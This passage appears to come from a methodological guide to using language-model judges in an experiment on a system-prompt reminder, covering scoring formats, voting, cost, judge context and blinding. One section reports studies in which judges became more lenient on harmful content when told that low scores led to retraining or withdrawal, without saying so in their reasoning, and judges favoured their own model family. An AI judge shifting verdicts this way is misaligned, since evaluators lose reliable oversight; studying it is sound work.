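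Wen and colleagues built a larger test, with 842 instructions and 6,011 responses from 16 models. People labelled whether each response followed each constraint, except for constraints that an existing program could check. The responses followed 74.6% of the constraints. The table gives F1 scores for some of the judges.

| Judge | F1 on followed constraints | F1 on violated constraints |
|---|---|---|
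| Human annotators | 0.923 | 0.744 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.909 | 0.681 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.887 | 0.610 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.880 | 0.531 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.882 | 0.496 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 0.853 | 0.336 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.801 | 0.151 |

The judges differ almost entirely in the right-hand column. A judge that passed everything would score roughly 0.85 on followed constraints, about the same as Qwen-3-32B, and zero on violated ones. Violations were harder for people too. These judges date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may do better, but a team should still ask for a judge's results on violations, not just an overall figure.

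The judges did best on numerical and format constraints, many of which code could check anyway. They did worst on style and on "situation" constraints, which require the model to play a role or respond within a given scenario. They also fell furthest behind people on these two types. Constraints that apply only under some condition were harder to judge than simple ones, so judges may also struggle with the advice constraint. Accuracy was also lower when instructions contained more constraints and when stronger models wrote the responses.

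Wen and colleagues also compared asking judges for a verdict on each constraint with asking which of two responses follows the instruction better overall. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the human ranking of responses and 0 is none, GLM-4.6 scored 0.422 with separate verdicts and 0.270 with overall comparisons. Overall comparisons did particularly badly when the system prompt and the user made conflicting demands. Most judges then preferred the response that obeyed the user, although the benchmark gives the system prompt priority. The separate verdicts in this study all came from one call, so a team that batches its criteria still gains a lot by asking about each one.

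### Yes or no, three labels, or a score

The team must also choose which kind of answer the judge can give. *Autorubric* compares formats on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations, with Gemini-3-Flash as the judge. On the one yes-or-no criterion, whether the reply was factually accurate, the judge matched the reference label 87% of the time. On four criteria with ordered levels, such as helpfulness, it matched exactly only 38% to 58% of the time but was within one level 85% to 93% of the time. It also tended to choose the ends of the scale. The sixth criterion was whether the reply was the right length, and the judge caught 70% of the replies that were too brief but only 14% of those that were too long.

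This doesn't prove that yes-or-no questions are more reliable. There was only one, it concerned a different quality, and a judge is more likely to be right by luck with two options than with five. Naturalness, an ordered criterion, had the highest kappa of the six, but that kappa gives credit for near misses, so it isn't directly comparable. *Autorubric* recommends choosing the format that fits the quality. Compliance usually has a threshold, which suits a yes-or-no question. Judges use a "partial" label badly, and the team would still have to decide whether a partial counts as compliance.

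A score from 0 to 10 seems to carry more information, but the team must turn it into a compliance rate, and the cut-off can decide the result. Suppose the judge gives these scores:

| Score | Without the reminder | With the reminder |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 60% of responses | 70% |
| 6 | 25% | 15% |
| 3 | 15% | 15% |

If 5 or more counts as a pass, both arms have 85% compliance and the reminder has no effect. With a cut-off of 7, the reminder raises compliance by 10 points, from 60% to 70%. The average score rises from 6.75 to 6.95, which is hard to interpret. The scores don't show which cut-off matches the constraint, so the team would need human labels to set one. *Autorubric* uses a few described levels instead of free numerical scores. It cites earlier work in which judges gave most responses the same score, such as 3 out of 5, and returned whole numbers even when asked for decimals.

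Graded scores make more sense when they come from code. The programs in Purpura and colleagues' benchmark return a value between 0 and 1 for how far a response complies. If a program returns 0.9 because nine of ten sentences are within the length limit, anyone can check the count. When a judge gives 9 out of 10 for "no unrequested advice", there is no defined count to check.

### Asking the same judge again

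Since verdicts vary between runs, evaluators often ask the judge the same question several times and take the majority. How much this helps depends on *p*, the probability that one call gives the right verdict on a particular response and criterion. If the calls are independent, a majority of three is right with probability *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*). Voting therefore reduces errors the judge makes occasionally, but increases those it makes more than half the time. When *p* is 0.9, the majority is right with probability 0.97 for three votes and 0.99 for five. When *p* is 0.3, the probability falls to 0.22 for three votes and 0.16 for five.

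In RuVerBench, GPT-OSS-120B was right more often than wrong on about 80% of the coding items, and voting brought its accuracy on those items close to 100%. On the other 20%, taking a majority of five votes lowered its accuracy from 10.5% with a single call to 4.4%. Compared with a single call, its overall score was 0.6 points higher with three votes and 3.6 points lower with nine. The other five judges gained between 0.3 and 4.3 points from five votes on coding trajectories, and no judge gained more than 1.1 points on research reports. Most of the benefit came from the first three to five votes.

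Gains from repeated votes were similarly modest in other studies. In Wen and colleagues' tests, five votes raised GLM-4.6's ranking score from 0.422 to 0.484 and Qwen-3-32B's from 0.285 to 0.296, and nine votes were no better than five. Turning off reasoning had a larger effect on GLM-4.6, lowering its score to 0.284. In *Autorubric*, repeated votes raised Gemini-3-Flash's accuracy by at most 1.1 points and lowered GPT-5.4-nano's by 2.0 to 4.1, though each setting was run only once. Before paying for repeats, a team should check on a small sample whether its judge's errors change from run to run, because more votes won't remove errors that stay the same.

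### Counting the calls

Suppose the team wants verdicts on all six criteria and three votes for each.

| Procedure | Calculation | Calls |
|---|---|---|
| Single-criterion | 800 responses × 6 criteria × 3 repeats | 14,400 |
| Batched | 800 responses × 3 repeats | 2,400 |

Both procedures produce 14,400 verdicts. Grading one criterion per call takes six times as many calls, but it need not cost six times as much. In Rao and Callison-Burch's comparison, single-criterion grading took 4.9 times as many calls but cost 1.8 times as much for Luna and Gemini and 1.2 times as much for DeepSeek. They attribute the smaller increase in cost mostly to the judge's output, which made up more than half of the cost. The judge writes a verdict and an explanation for every criterion under either procedure.

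At the average price per call in that study, 14,400 separate calls to Luna would cost about $5.30 and 2,400 batched calls about $2.40. With Gemini, they would cost about $59 and $27. Batches of six criteria would cost slightly more than these estimates, so batching would save at most a few tens of dollars in an experiment of this size. It may also save little time, because separate calls can run in parallel. Luna's single-criterion run took 859 seconds with up to 16 calls at a time, and its batched run took 802 seconds with eight.

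The order of the template's parts also affects the price. Many providers charge less for the opening of a prompt if it matches the opening of a recent one. Rao and Callison-Burch's prompts put the criterion before the response, so calls about the same response shared little more than the general instructions. Both templates above put the reply first, so six separate calls about one reply can share everything up to the question. The saving grows with the length of the shared text. Since layout can change verdicts, the team should settle the order before it tests the judge.

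For the reminder experiment, the team needs only the verdict on unrequested advice. Grading that criterion alone with three votes takes 800 × 3 = 2,400 calls, the same as grading all six together three times, and the other criteria can't influence the verdict. The team therefore grades it alone, and can batch the other five if it wants them for a general report on the assistant. It should combine the three verdicts on each response into one before comparing the arms, because extra votes don't add to the 800 observations.

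## Choosing how much context the judge sees

The templates for grading the assistant's replies contain the user's message, the reply and the criterion. They leave out the system prompt and any earlier turns. A team could instead show the judge only the reply and the criterion, or add more context, up to everything the assistant received. Researchers who build judges disagree about which is better.

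### Self-contained criteria and copied constraints

*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automatically writes grading criteria for open-ended tasks. The judge is context-free, meaning that it reads one response and one criterion but not the task that prompted the response. This works only if each criterion contains everything the judge needs to apply it, which the paper's guide to writing criteria requires.

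One study tested a judge that saw the response and the criterion but not the task. On more than 3,400 pairs of response and criterion that experts had graded, the judge's kappa with the experts was between 0.556 and 0.581, depending on the model. On a subset of 367 pairs, GPT-5 mini reached 0.455, while people without the expertise reached only 0.281. A judge without context can therefore do reasonably well when experts have written the criteria. The results don't show how much including the task would have helped, because both judge prompts in the study left it out.

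Criteria written by a model are not always self-contained, even when the model has the guide. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks what to do for a friend who has eaten peanuts and is struggling to breathe. One generated criterion says the response must not invent details about the friend "that were not given in the prompt", but the judge never sees the prompt. A later step removed this criterion, but only because a weak response could easily pass it.

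Wen, Niu and colleagues (2025) take the opposite position in *IF-CRITIC*. They trained a model to grade a response on all of an instruction's constraints in one pass, and they give it the whole instruction along with the list of constraints and the response. In their guideline for the people who labeled responses to test the model, they also said to consider "the complete context of the instructions" and not to interpret a constraint in isolation.

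The two groups differ partly because they get their criteria in different ways. Tkachenko and colleagues' system writes new sentences, which can include any missing facts. Wen and colleagues' system copies constraints word for word from the instruction, and a copied constraint can lose its meaning without the surrounding text. One of their instructions requires an explanation of machine learning in five stages, with cooking analogies "within each stage". The analogy requirement alone does not specify what counts as a stage, so a judge would need either the full instruction or a criterion that named the stages.

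A judge can see more context and still grade each criterion separately. The judge in *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), a benchmark for spoken dialogue, reads the conversation history and grades the last response on one criterion at a time.

### Why experimenters leave context out

In an experiment, hiding context can also blind the judge to which arm a response came from, because the treatment is often text in the system prompt or an earlier turn. In the reminder experiment, the two system prompts differ only in the reminder. A judge that reads the reminder might apply the constraint more strictly, or might assume that the assistant complied because it was told twice.

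Either reaction would distort the measured effect. Suppose the judge makes no mistakes in the arm without the reminder, where compliance is 60%. In the arm with the reminder, 280 of 400 replies comply, so the true effect is 10 points. If the reminder leads the judge to fail 28 of the compliant replies, measured compliance in that arm is 63% and the measured effect is 3 points. If it instead leads the judge to pass 24 of the 120 non-compliant replies, measured compliance is 76% and the measured effect is 16 points.

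Guerra and colleagues found that judges rated the same answers differently when shown the peers' views that the model had read before answering. Some judges' ratings shifted in the opposite direction from others'. Two studies of one system could therefore reach different conclusions just because one judge read the interaction and the other did not. Guerra and colleagues recommend reporting what the judge received and keeping it comparable across the systems in a study.

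Earlier turns can reveal the experimental condition as easily as a system prompt can. *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026) introduces DriftBench, in which a model writes a proposal from a brief and revises it over several turns. In one condition the user only says "Continue", while in another the user makes demands such as "Make it more novel". Anyone who reads the transcript can tell which condition it came from.

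### What the response alone cannot settle

A judge that sees only the response can't reliably grade a criterion that depends on something outside it. For example, a reply that explains a dishwasher error code and adds a tip about descaling breaks a constraint against unrequested information if the user asked only what the code meant, but complies if the user also asked how to stop the error coming back. Without the user's request, the judge receives identical text in both cases, so it has no basis for giving different verdicts, however capable it is.

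A team can sometimes avoid the problem by putting the missing fact into the criterion. *MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande et al., 2025) did this for 273 test conversations of up to ten turns. In one, a user mentions early on that his girlfriend has a nut allergy and later asks for dessert recipes to make for her. A good response avoids nuts without a reminder from the user. The judge sees only the final response and a question that a person wrote for that conversation, asking whether any of the recipes contain nuts.

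With questions like this, the judge agreed with human raters 93.95% of the time. A judge that read the full conversation and only general criteria for the type of challenge agreed 37.33% of the time. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues suggest that this judge had to solve the problem in the conversation, and every model they tested failed more than half of these problems.

The two judges differed in the question as well as the context, so the gap does not show that conversations confuse judges. The first judge had a specific question whose writer had already worked out what mattered. The benchmark also favours that judge because it excludes conversations for which current models could not answer the written question. The models date from 2024, and newer ones would probably do better with the full conversation. The study shows that a precise question can replace a long history when someone has time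 to write one for each conversation. People spent an average of 73.6 minutes on each test example, including its question, even when starting from a machine-written draft.

A judge can resolve some references more easily if it sees the text they refer to. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) used two-turn questions, where the second turn could refer to the answer to the first. When the researchers split the turns between two prompts, the judge had trouble finding the earlier answer, and in one case GPT-4 reached a wrong verdict because it relied on the wrong text. Putting the complete conversation in one prompt and telling the judge to focus on the second question greatly reduced the problem.

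### Judges with and without the source

The most detailed measurements of missing context come from Kumar and colleagues in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*. They gave the same judge the same outputs twice, with the same prompt and settings, once without the material that the output had to respect and once with it. They call the judge without the material "blind", but "uninformed" is clearer. The table shows what the judge saw each time in four of the tests, and its balanced accuracy, where 0.5 is chance.

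| Outputs | Uninformed judge saw | Informed judge also saw | Uninformed | Informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual claims (LLM-AggreFact) | the claim | the source document | 0.565–0.587 | 0.775–0.795 |
| News summaries (FRANK) | the summary | the article | 0.565 | 0.769 |
| Answers to questions (HaluEval QA) | the question and answer | the facts needed to answer | 0.645 | 0.852 |
| Dialogue replies (HaluEval) | the dialogue and reply | the facts behind the reply | 0.614 | 0.639 |

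The first row covers 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported, and the ranges cover three judges. Claude Opus 4.8 cost 10 to 17 times as much per token as Gemini 2.5 Flash, but without the document the three judges' scores differed by at most 0.022. The worst judge with the document did far better than the best judge without it, partly because the document led to fewer supported claims being marked as unsupported. For one judge, the share of supported claims marked this way fell from 43% to 15%.

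One case from another test shows why an uninformed judge misses errors. An assistant was asked what it typically costs to add a second storey to a house. It had retrieved three passages and answered that they did not contain enough information to say. The uninformed judge found nothing wrong with this answer in three runs, since it was fluent and suitably cautious. When the judge also saw the passages, it pointed out that one gave a price range per square foot.

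Kumar and colleagues found that a judge caught almost as many errors when it saw only a small part of the source. On 166 answers to questions, they gave it the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the text. It found 90.8% of the marked errors, compared with 92.7% with the full source. It also made slightly more false accusations (3.73 per error-free answer, up from 3.36), so the result missed the target they had set in advance. When they gave it only the other 89% of the source, false accusations nearly tripled.

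These results also apply to compliance grading when a criterion depends on a fact outside the text being graded. The judge of factual claims was asked whether the document supported the claim but did not have the document. A judge checking for unrequested advice without context would likewise have the criterion but not the user's request.

### A judge without the requirements

In the same paper's IFEval test, described earlier, models met 84% of constraints at first but only 70% after revising their responses using reports from an uninformed judge. This drop concerns a different kind of missing information, so it isn't evidence against context-free judging.

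That judge saw only the response, not the user's constraints, such as a ban on commas or a minimum length, so it could only report whatever looked wrong. Across 1,080 responses with 1,664 constraints, the models fixed 90 constraints and broke 331. Of the 331, the judge had flagged 185 that the response already met, and the models broke the other 146 while making edits aimed at something else. When the models were free to revise without a report, they fixed 98 and broke 56.

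In a further test on 300 of the responses, Kumar and colleagues varied how many of the constraints the judge saw. Compliance after revision fell by 12 points when the judge saw none of them, but rose by 4.2 points when it saw 63% and by 4.8 when it saw all. The fall from 84% to 70% occurred with a judge that had not been given the criterion. It is therefore a good reason not to ask a judge whether a response is "good" without stating the requirement, but it is little evidence about the effect of hiding the system prompt from a judge that has the criterion.

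Showing the judge the user's request did not make up for the missing requirements. In an exploratory run, the judge saw each response with the user's request. Another model had removed every constraint from the request, to mimic constraints hidden in a system prompt. Compliance after revision still fell by 8 points, and two repeats gave almost the same figure. A team that hides the system prompt therefore needs to state the constraint it wants to grade in the criterion, rather than ask a general question about quality.

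The paper's measurements deserve more weight than its theory, which comes from cybernetics, the study of how machines and organisms regulate themselves. Kumar and colleagues wrote down 83 predictions before testing them. They tested 81, of which 32 met the target and 18 came out in the opposite direction. Most of the numerical predictions derived from the theory failed, but the predictions comparing uninformed and informed judges held. The team kept its record of the predictions in a private repository, so outsiders can't yet verify when they were written.

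### When more context makes a judge worse

Showing the judge everything that doesn't reveal the arm also has risks, because extra text can mislead a judge, especially if it looks relevant. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the true source with one from another item of the same kind, false accusations rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. With the true source, there were 7.5.

A correct reference answer can mislead a judge too. For news summaries, adding a good human-written summary to the article lowered balanced accuracy from 0.769 to 0.618. The judge began to fault true sentences, probably because the human summary did not mention them. For questions with only one right answer, a reference answer helped. Many different replies can comply with "no unrequested advice", just as an article can have many good summaries, so the team should not show its judge a sample of a good reply.

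Even the user's question can make a judge less accurate. On HaluEval QA, the uninformed judge wrongly flagged 54% of correct answers when given the question and 20% when given only the answer. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the judge, given the question, formed its own idea of the right answer and penalised anything else, though the two prompts also differed in wording. A team should therefore show the judge the user's message for criteria that depend on it and leave it out for others, such as formal tone.

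Clearly irrelevant text seems to matter less. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) tested judges that decide whether requests and responses are safe. Information explaining the user's request helped consistently on one dataset and made no significant difference on another. Completely irrelevant information barely changed most judges' scores. Kumar and colleagues found that mixing the true source with up to ten irrelevant documents lowered recall by only 2 to 5 points. A judge can probably ignore a document on an unrelated subject more easily than one that might have been the source.

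### What the advice judge needs

Draft 3 of the advice criterion tests whether the reply recommends something on a subject the user did not ask for advice about. The judge therefore needs to see what the user asked. It does not need the system prompt, because the criterion already includes the constraint and defines its terms.

Leaving out the user's message would introduce bias as well as random errors. Suppose that 80 of the 240 compliant replies without the reminder contain advice that the user requested. The reminder makes the assistant more cautious about all advice, so only 40 of the 280 compliant replies with the reminder contain any. A context-free judge that treats all advice as unrequested would wrongly fail 80 compliant replies without the reminder but only 40 with it.

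| | Without the reminder | With the reminder | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| True compliance | 240 of 400 (60%) | 280 of 400 (70%) | 10 points |
| Context-free judge | 160 of 400 (40%) | 240 of 400 (60%) | 20 points |

Some users who wanted advice no longer received it. The judge would count this harm as better compliance, which would double the measured effect.

The team sent the same 400 user messages to both arms, so the messages cannot reveal which arm a reply came from. It shows the judge the last user message, the reply and Draft 3, but not the system prompt. It includes the full message rather than a summary. When Kumar and colleagues asked a judge to restate long source documents before grading summaries of them, its accuracy fell from 0.700 to 0.665, even though most of the restatements were faithful.

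The judge sometimes needs more than the last message. A user might ask "any tips for looking after this machine?", answer the assistant's question about the model number, and only then receive the advice. The judge then needs to see the earlier request too. The team can add the user's earlier messages if they are the same in both arms. It should be more careful with the assistant's earlier replies, which may differ between arms because the assistant wrote them with or without the reminder.

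### Finding the least context that decides a criterion

A workable rule is to show the judge only as much text as a careful person would need to decide whether a reply meets the criterion. To find that amount, the team gives a colleague the criterion and 20 spare replies, with nothing else. Whenever the colleague can't decide, they write down which fact is missing. The team then gives the judge that fact in the narrowest form that works.

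| Criterion | Fact missing from the reply | What to add |
|---|---|---|
| The reply has a formal tone | none | nothing |
| The reply states the correct return deadline | the deadline, the same for every user | the date, written into the criterion |
| The reply contains no unrequested advice | what this user asked for | the user's message |
| The reply does not contradict the assistant's previous one | what the previous reply said | the previous reply, after checking whether it reveals the arm |

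Facts that are the same for every reply belong in the criterion, which keeps the input short. Facts that vary between conversations usually have to come from the conversation itself, unless the team can write a question for each conversation, as Sirdeshmukh and colleagues did. If the only text that lets the judge decide a criterion also reveals which arm the reply came from, the team can grade every reply first without that text and then with it, and report whether the verdicts change, as Guerra and colleagues suggest.

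The team then tests its choice by regrading a sample with the full context, which should be the only change between the two runs. *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (2026) is a good example. The researchers noticed that their three judges had received information that was not in any human rater's instructions. They had the same judges regrade the same responses with the same rubric, removing only that information, and compared the results.

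For the reminder experiment, the team takes 100 spare replies, 50 from each arm, and grades them again, this time showing the judge the whole conversation and the system prompt. All 100 gradings use the system prompt without the reminder, so that it doesn't reveal which arm a reply came from. When the team earlier reran Draft 3 unchanged on 100 replies, 3 verdicts changed.

Suppose 11 verdicts change this time. The team reads all 11, because a change doesn't show which verdict is right. In five, the user had asked for advice in an earlier message, so the reply should have passed, and the judge needs to see those earlier messages. In three, the judge failed the reply for breaking a different rule in the system prompt, such as the 120-word limit, which is a reason not to show the judge the system prompt. The remaining three involve borderline sentences, and about that many verdicts would change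 if the judge were rerun with the same context.

The team should also check which arm the changed verdicts came from. If the five replies with earlier requests are spread evenly, showing only the last message lowers measured compliance by a similar amount in both arms. If all five are among the 50 replies with the reminder, it lowers measured compliance in that arm alone by 10 points, which is as large as the effect the team wants to measure. Five replies are too few to be conclusive, so the team would add the earlier messages and run the test again on new replies. Even if no verdict changes among 100 replies, the true rate of change could be as high as about 3%.

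## Hiding the experimental arm from the judge

Withholding the system prompt removes the most obvious sign of which arm a reply came from. A file name, a remark in the reply or the wording of the criterion could still reveal the arm, and the judge might then grade the two arms differently. The practice of hiding the arm comes from medical trials, where researchers have long faced the same problem.

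### Blinded and unblinded assessors in medical trials

In many trials an outcome assessor decides whether a patient has recovered, for example whether a wound has healed. The assessor is blinded if they don't know which treatment the patient received. The most direct way to measure the effect of blinding is to have blinded and unblinded assessors judge the same outcome in the same trial. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) analysed 21 trials that had done this, with 4,391 patients. Most of the outcomes depended on the assessor's judgement.

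The study compared the odds ratios from unblinded and blinded assessors. The odds of failure are the number of patients who did not recover divided by the number who did, and the odds ratio is the treated group's odds divided by the control group's. A lower ratio makes the treatment look better. On average, the unblinded assessors' ratio was 0.64 times the blinded assessors' (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96), an exaggeration of 36%. The exaggeration varied widely between trials, and in six of the 21 the unblinded assessors' results were no more optimistic than the blinded assessors'.

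Blinded and unblinded assessors agreed on 78% of patients in the median trial, and changing the verdicts on a median of 3% of patients would have removed the difference between their results. The disagreements mattered because unblinded assessors recorded 35% fewer failures than blinded ones in the treated groups, but only 18% fewer in the control groups.

The same exaggeration would nearly double the effect in the reminder experiment. The odds of non-compliance are 160/240 without the reminder and 120/280 with it, which gives an odds ratio of 0.64. Multiplying this by the exaggeration factor, which is coincidentally also 0.64, gives 0.41. If the judge made no mistakes in the arm without the reminder, compliance in the other arm would appear to be about 78%, and the effect would appear to be about 18 points instead of 10. An error of this size would require only 34 wrong verdicts out of 800.

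Other reviews found less bias. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* reports almost no difference between trials with and without blinded assessors when objective and subjective outcomes are combined (a ratio of 1.01). *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* found no difference across 858 trials, even for subjective harms. Both reviews compared separate trials, which may differ in many ways other than blinding. *The impact of blinding on trial results* used both comparisons of this kind (low-certainty evidence) and comparisons within trials (moderate-certainty evidence), and both suggested that unblinded assessors overestimate benefits. Blinding is also safer because no analysis can reliably correct for the bias afterwards, as *Blinding in Clinical Trials* points out.

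### What judges react to besides the response

Several experiments have shown that language-model judges change their verdicts on identical text when the information around it changes. But we can't use the medical figures to estimate how much an unblinded model would exaggerate an effect, because a model has no professional stake in the result.

In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) told judges how their verdicts would affect the models being judged. Three judges decided whether each of 1,520 fixed responses was safe, first with a neutral system prompt and then with a short notice added to it. One notice said that models with low scores would be retrained, another that they would be permanently withdrawn, and a third that models with high scores would be released to millions of users.

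The judges tended to become more lenient. In the largest shift on the safety benchmarks, a version of DeepSeek-R1 marked 33.1% of subtly harmful responses as unsafe without a notice but only 23.3% when told about the release to millions, although that notice ought to have made it more careful. But on a second benchmark, the same notice made the same judge slightly stricter (from 34.9% to 37.2%). Gupta and colleagues report average shifts of 2.2 to 3.5 points towards leniency, though averaging the detailed results in their appendix gives 0.3 to 2.6 points. The effect therefore seems real but small on average. The three judges are open models from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

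A keyword search found no mention of the consequences in DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) likewise found that judges rarely acknowledged cues about a text's origin, even when the cues had changed their verdicts. A team therefore can't rely on a judge's explanations to show whether it was influenced. The team should leave the study's purpose out of the judge's prompt, including the fact that the study is testing a reminder.

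Showing judges the model names has had mixed effects. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight judges ranked answers to 200 medical questions with and without the names of the models that wrote them. Without names, the judges' bias towards their own model's answers averaged 1.24 rank positions. Showing the names reduced this by only 0.09. Gemini 3.1 Pro's bias fell from 0.78 to 0.54, while two Qwen judges showed no clear change.

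Names mattered more in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), which labelled research proposals as written either by the judge itself or by another model. The label raised the scores of identical proposals for novelty and excitement and lowered them for feasibility, whereas the true author made no significant difference. The two results are compatible because the second study used a separate model to even out differences in style, which left judges with little information about the author except the label. The medical answers kept whatever features had led judges to favour their own model.

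*Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) had judges score 90 texts repeatedly under different file names, and found a small but persistent preference for names that suggested a human author. Uninformative names often led to lower scores than either human or model names. In *Do LLMs have opinions about other LLMs*, by contrast, models reviewing code had to choose between merging it and testing it first, and gpt-oss-120b chose testing more often when the prompt named any author at all. It did so most often for "an external assistant", a label with no reputation. There may therefore be no neutral label that brings out a judge's "true" verdict, but hiding the arm means that whatever bias remains applies to both arms.

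### Hiding the arm, step by step

To make its judge arm-blind, the team can work in this order:

1. Give each of the 800 replies its own random identifier, such as "k7f3", and record in a separate key file which arm and conversation it belongs to.
2. Build the judge's input from a short list of permitted fields (the user's message, the reply and the criterion). This is safer than starting with the full record and deleting whatever looks revealing.
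3. Remove self-assessments from the replies under a written rule, and apply the same rule and the same formatting to both arms.
4. Shuffle all 800 replies into one random order and grade them in a single run, with the same criterion text and settings throughout.
5. Settle every unreadable output and save the final verdicts before anyone opens the key.

Each reply should have its own random identifier. Numbering one arm's replies 1 to 400 and the other's 401 to 800 would reveal the arms. If all replies from one arm share a code, the judge or an analyst can tell which ones belong together, even without knowing what the code means.

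Shuffling matters even when each call to the judge contains one reply and no history from earlier calls. If the team grades one arm on Monday and the other on Tuesday, and the provider changes the model overnight, any resulting shift in grades will look like an effect of the reminder. In a shuffled run, the model change affects both arms about equally.

A self-assessment is a remark in which the assistant describes its own compliance, such as "I've kept to your question and left out any extra tips." Suppose 20 non-compliant replies in the reminder arm contain such a remark and the judge passes them because of it. If the judge makes no other mistakes, it passes 300 of the 400 replies instead of 280, and the measured effect rises from 10 points to 15. The team can safely delete these remarks because they aren't advice and so cannot affect whether a reply complies. It should keep the original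 replies and list every deletion, since a rule that also removed some advice would create a new error.

Analysts, like judges, need to be blinded. *Sham-controlled trials in cardiovascular medicine* (2026) recommends stating separately whether patients, staff, assessors, adjudicators and analysts were blinded. In the reminder experiment, someone has to decide what to do if the judge returns an unreadable answer or quotes a sentence that is not in the reply. Someone who knows the arm might rerun the judge on disappointing cases but not on favourable ones. *HandsOnAid* reduced this risk by decoding its hashed configuration names only when it combined the scores, and by fixing its judge prompts before scoring any real answers.

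Published rating packets and prompts suggest what else to leave out. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) gave raters the policy, the transcript and the agent's actions, but withheld the experimental condition, the model's name, the reference answer and the automatic evaluators' verdicts. Seeing earlier verdicts can influence a rater as easily as knowing the arm can.

Servera Bondroit and Cabezas Martin (2026), in *Everything but the Software*, compared five ways of having AI agents build a small software package. They labelled the packets for judging with random identifiers, shuffled the packets and kept the mapping from identifiers to arms private. They acknowledge that their judge belonged to the same family as one of the tested models, and that traces of the treatment could remain in the packets. For example, agents in two of the five arms could leave handover files for the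 next session, and such a file would reveal the arm if it stayed in a packet.

Studies that show the judge several responses at once also need to randomise the labels on those responses. In *Beyond the Final Prompt*, Tannenbaum (2026) had a model answer the last message of 180 conversations in three ways: with the whole conversation, with a short summary of it, and with the last message alone. The judge saw the answers as A, B and C, with the letters assigned at random for each conversation. When it regraded 48 of the conversations with the letters rearranged, it gave the same verdict on the main question 91.7% of the time. The judge also read the whole conversation, so it could probably recognise some answers written without it, such as one that asked for a detail the user had already given. Hiding that clue would also have hidden the difference the study was measuring.

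Blinding can fail through an oversight. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) describes an attempt to have a model review a report without knowing its results. The prompt left out the figures, but it listed two files that contained them. When a judge can open files or follow links, the team has to check everything the judge can reach as well as the prompt.

### Criteria that fit only one arm

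Grading can be unfair even when both arms share the same criterion text, because the text may describe only one of them. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much this can distort grading. They tested models on pairs of everyday questions that differed in one fact. For example, someone going to a car wash 50 metres away should drive if they want to wash their car, because the car has to be there, but should walk if they only want to buy a gift card.

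A program had already extracted the choice from each of 480 responses, so Li and colleagues knew which were correct. They had GPT-5.4 grade the responses with two rubrics. The neutral rubric contained only the question, the correct answer and the response. The other also described the constraint from the first version of the question, such as needing a vehicle, even when GPT-5.4 was grading responses to the second version, where the constraint did not apply.

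| Responses | Judge agreed with the program: neutral rubric | Judge agreed with the program: shared rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint applies (360) | 360 | 360 |
| Constraint removed (120) | 120 | 25 |

Of the 120 responses to questions without the constraint, 96 were correct, but the judge with the shared rubric failed 95 of them. A researcher relying on this judge would have concluded that models almost never adapt when a constraint disappears, although most of these responses did.

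In that study the correct answer differed between conditions, so each condition needed its own reference answer. In the reminder experiment the standard is the same in both arms, and Draft 3 describes that standard without mentioning the reminder. Adding "the assistant has been reminded of this rule" would make the criterion false for half the replies and might make the judge stricter with all of them.

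Labels elsewhere in the judge's input can also influence an estimate. *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) examined whether people confide more in an AI companion that responds to them well. For 999 real conversations, one judge call labelled both the companion's behaviour and what the user disclosed. The judge's input also listed things the user might disclose, each labelled with how personal it was and how much trust it required. Good responses by the companion predicted deeper disclosure (regression coefficient 0.490).

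Liu and colleagues suspected that the judge had let one set of labels influence the other, so they split the work into two calls and hid the list from the call that labelled the companion's behaviour. The coefficient fell to 0.150, with a confidence interval that included zero. The fall can't be attributed to hiding the list alone, because the two tasks also no longer shared a call, and the judge could still see how much trust each item required when it labelled the user's disclosures. In a separate test on simulated users in the same paper, hiding the tone that the companion was supposed to adopt changed the main contrast by at most 0.06. A team therefore can't tell in advance how much hiding information will change its results.

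### What the judge can still recognise

A treatment that works changes the responses, so the judge may be able to infer the experimental arm from the text it reads. The reminder might make replies shorter, or lead the assistant to begin with "To answer just your question". The team can't remove every such trace without rewriting the text it wants to grade.

Replies that reveal their arm are also likely to come mostly from one arm. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a study of how coding agents treat a file of rules, graded 687 messages under random keys. In 21 of them the agent mentioned the rules file by name, and 17 of those came from the same arm. The study marked these messages as not blind. Dropping such replies from the reminder experiment would remove a particular kind of reply mostly from one arm, so the team should keep them and report the effect both with and without them.

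Judges can also favour text from their own model family even when the text is unlabelled. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) measured this with four families of open models. Each family's judge compared responses from every pair of families to 194 prompts, in both orders, making 9,312 judgements in total. No judge graded its own output. A response scored 1 if the judge chose it in both orders, 0.5 if the choice changed with the order, and 0 if the judge chose the other response both times, with ties counting as half. The paper averaged these scores to measure each judge family's support for each candidate family.

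The obvious way to look for bias is to ask whether the Qwen judge supports Qwen more than it supports the other families. But it may do so because Qwen's responses are better. Awuni and colleagues write the support that judge *j* gives family *c* as

*P*(*j*, *c*) = 0.5 + *b*(*c*) + *g*(*j*, *c*),

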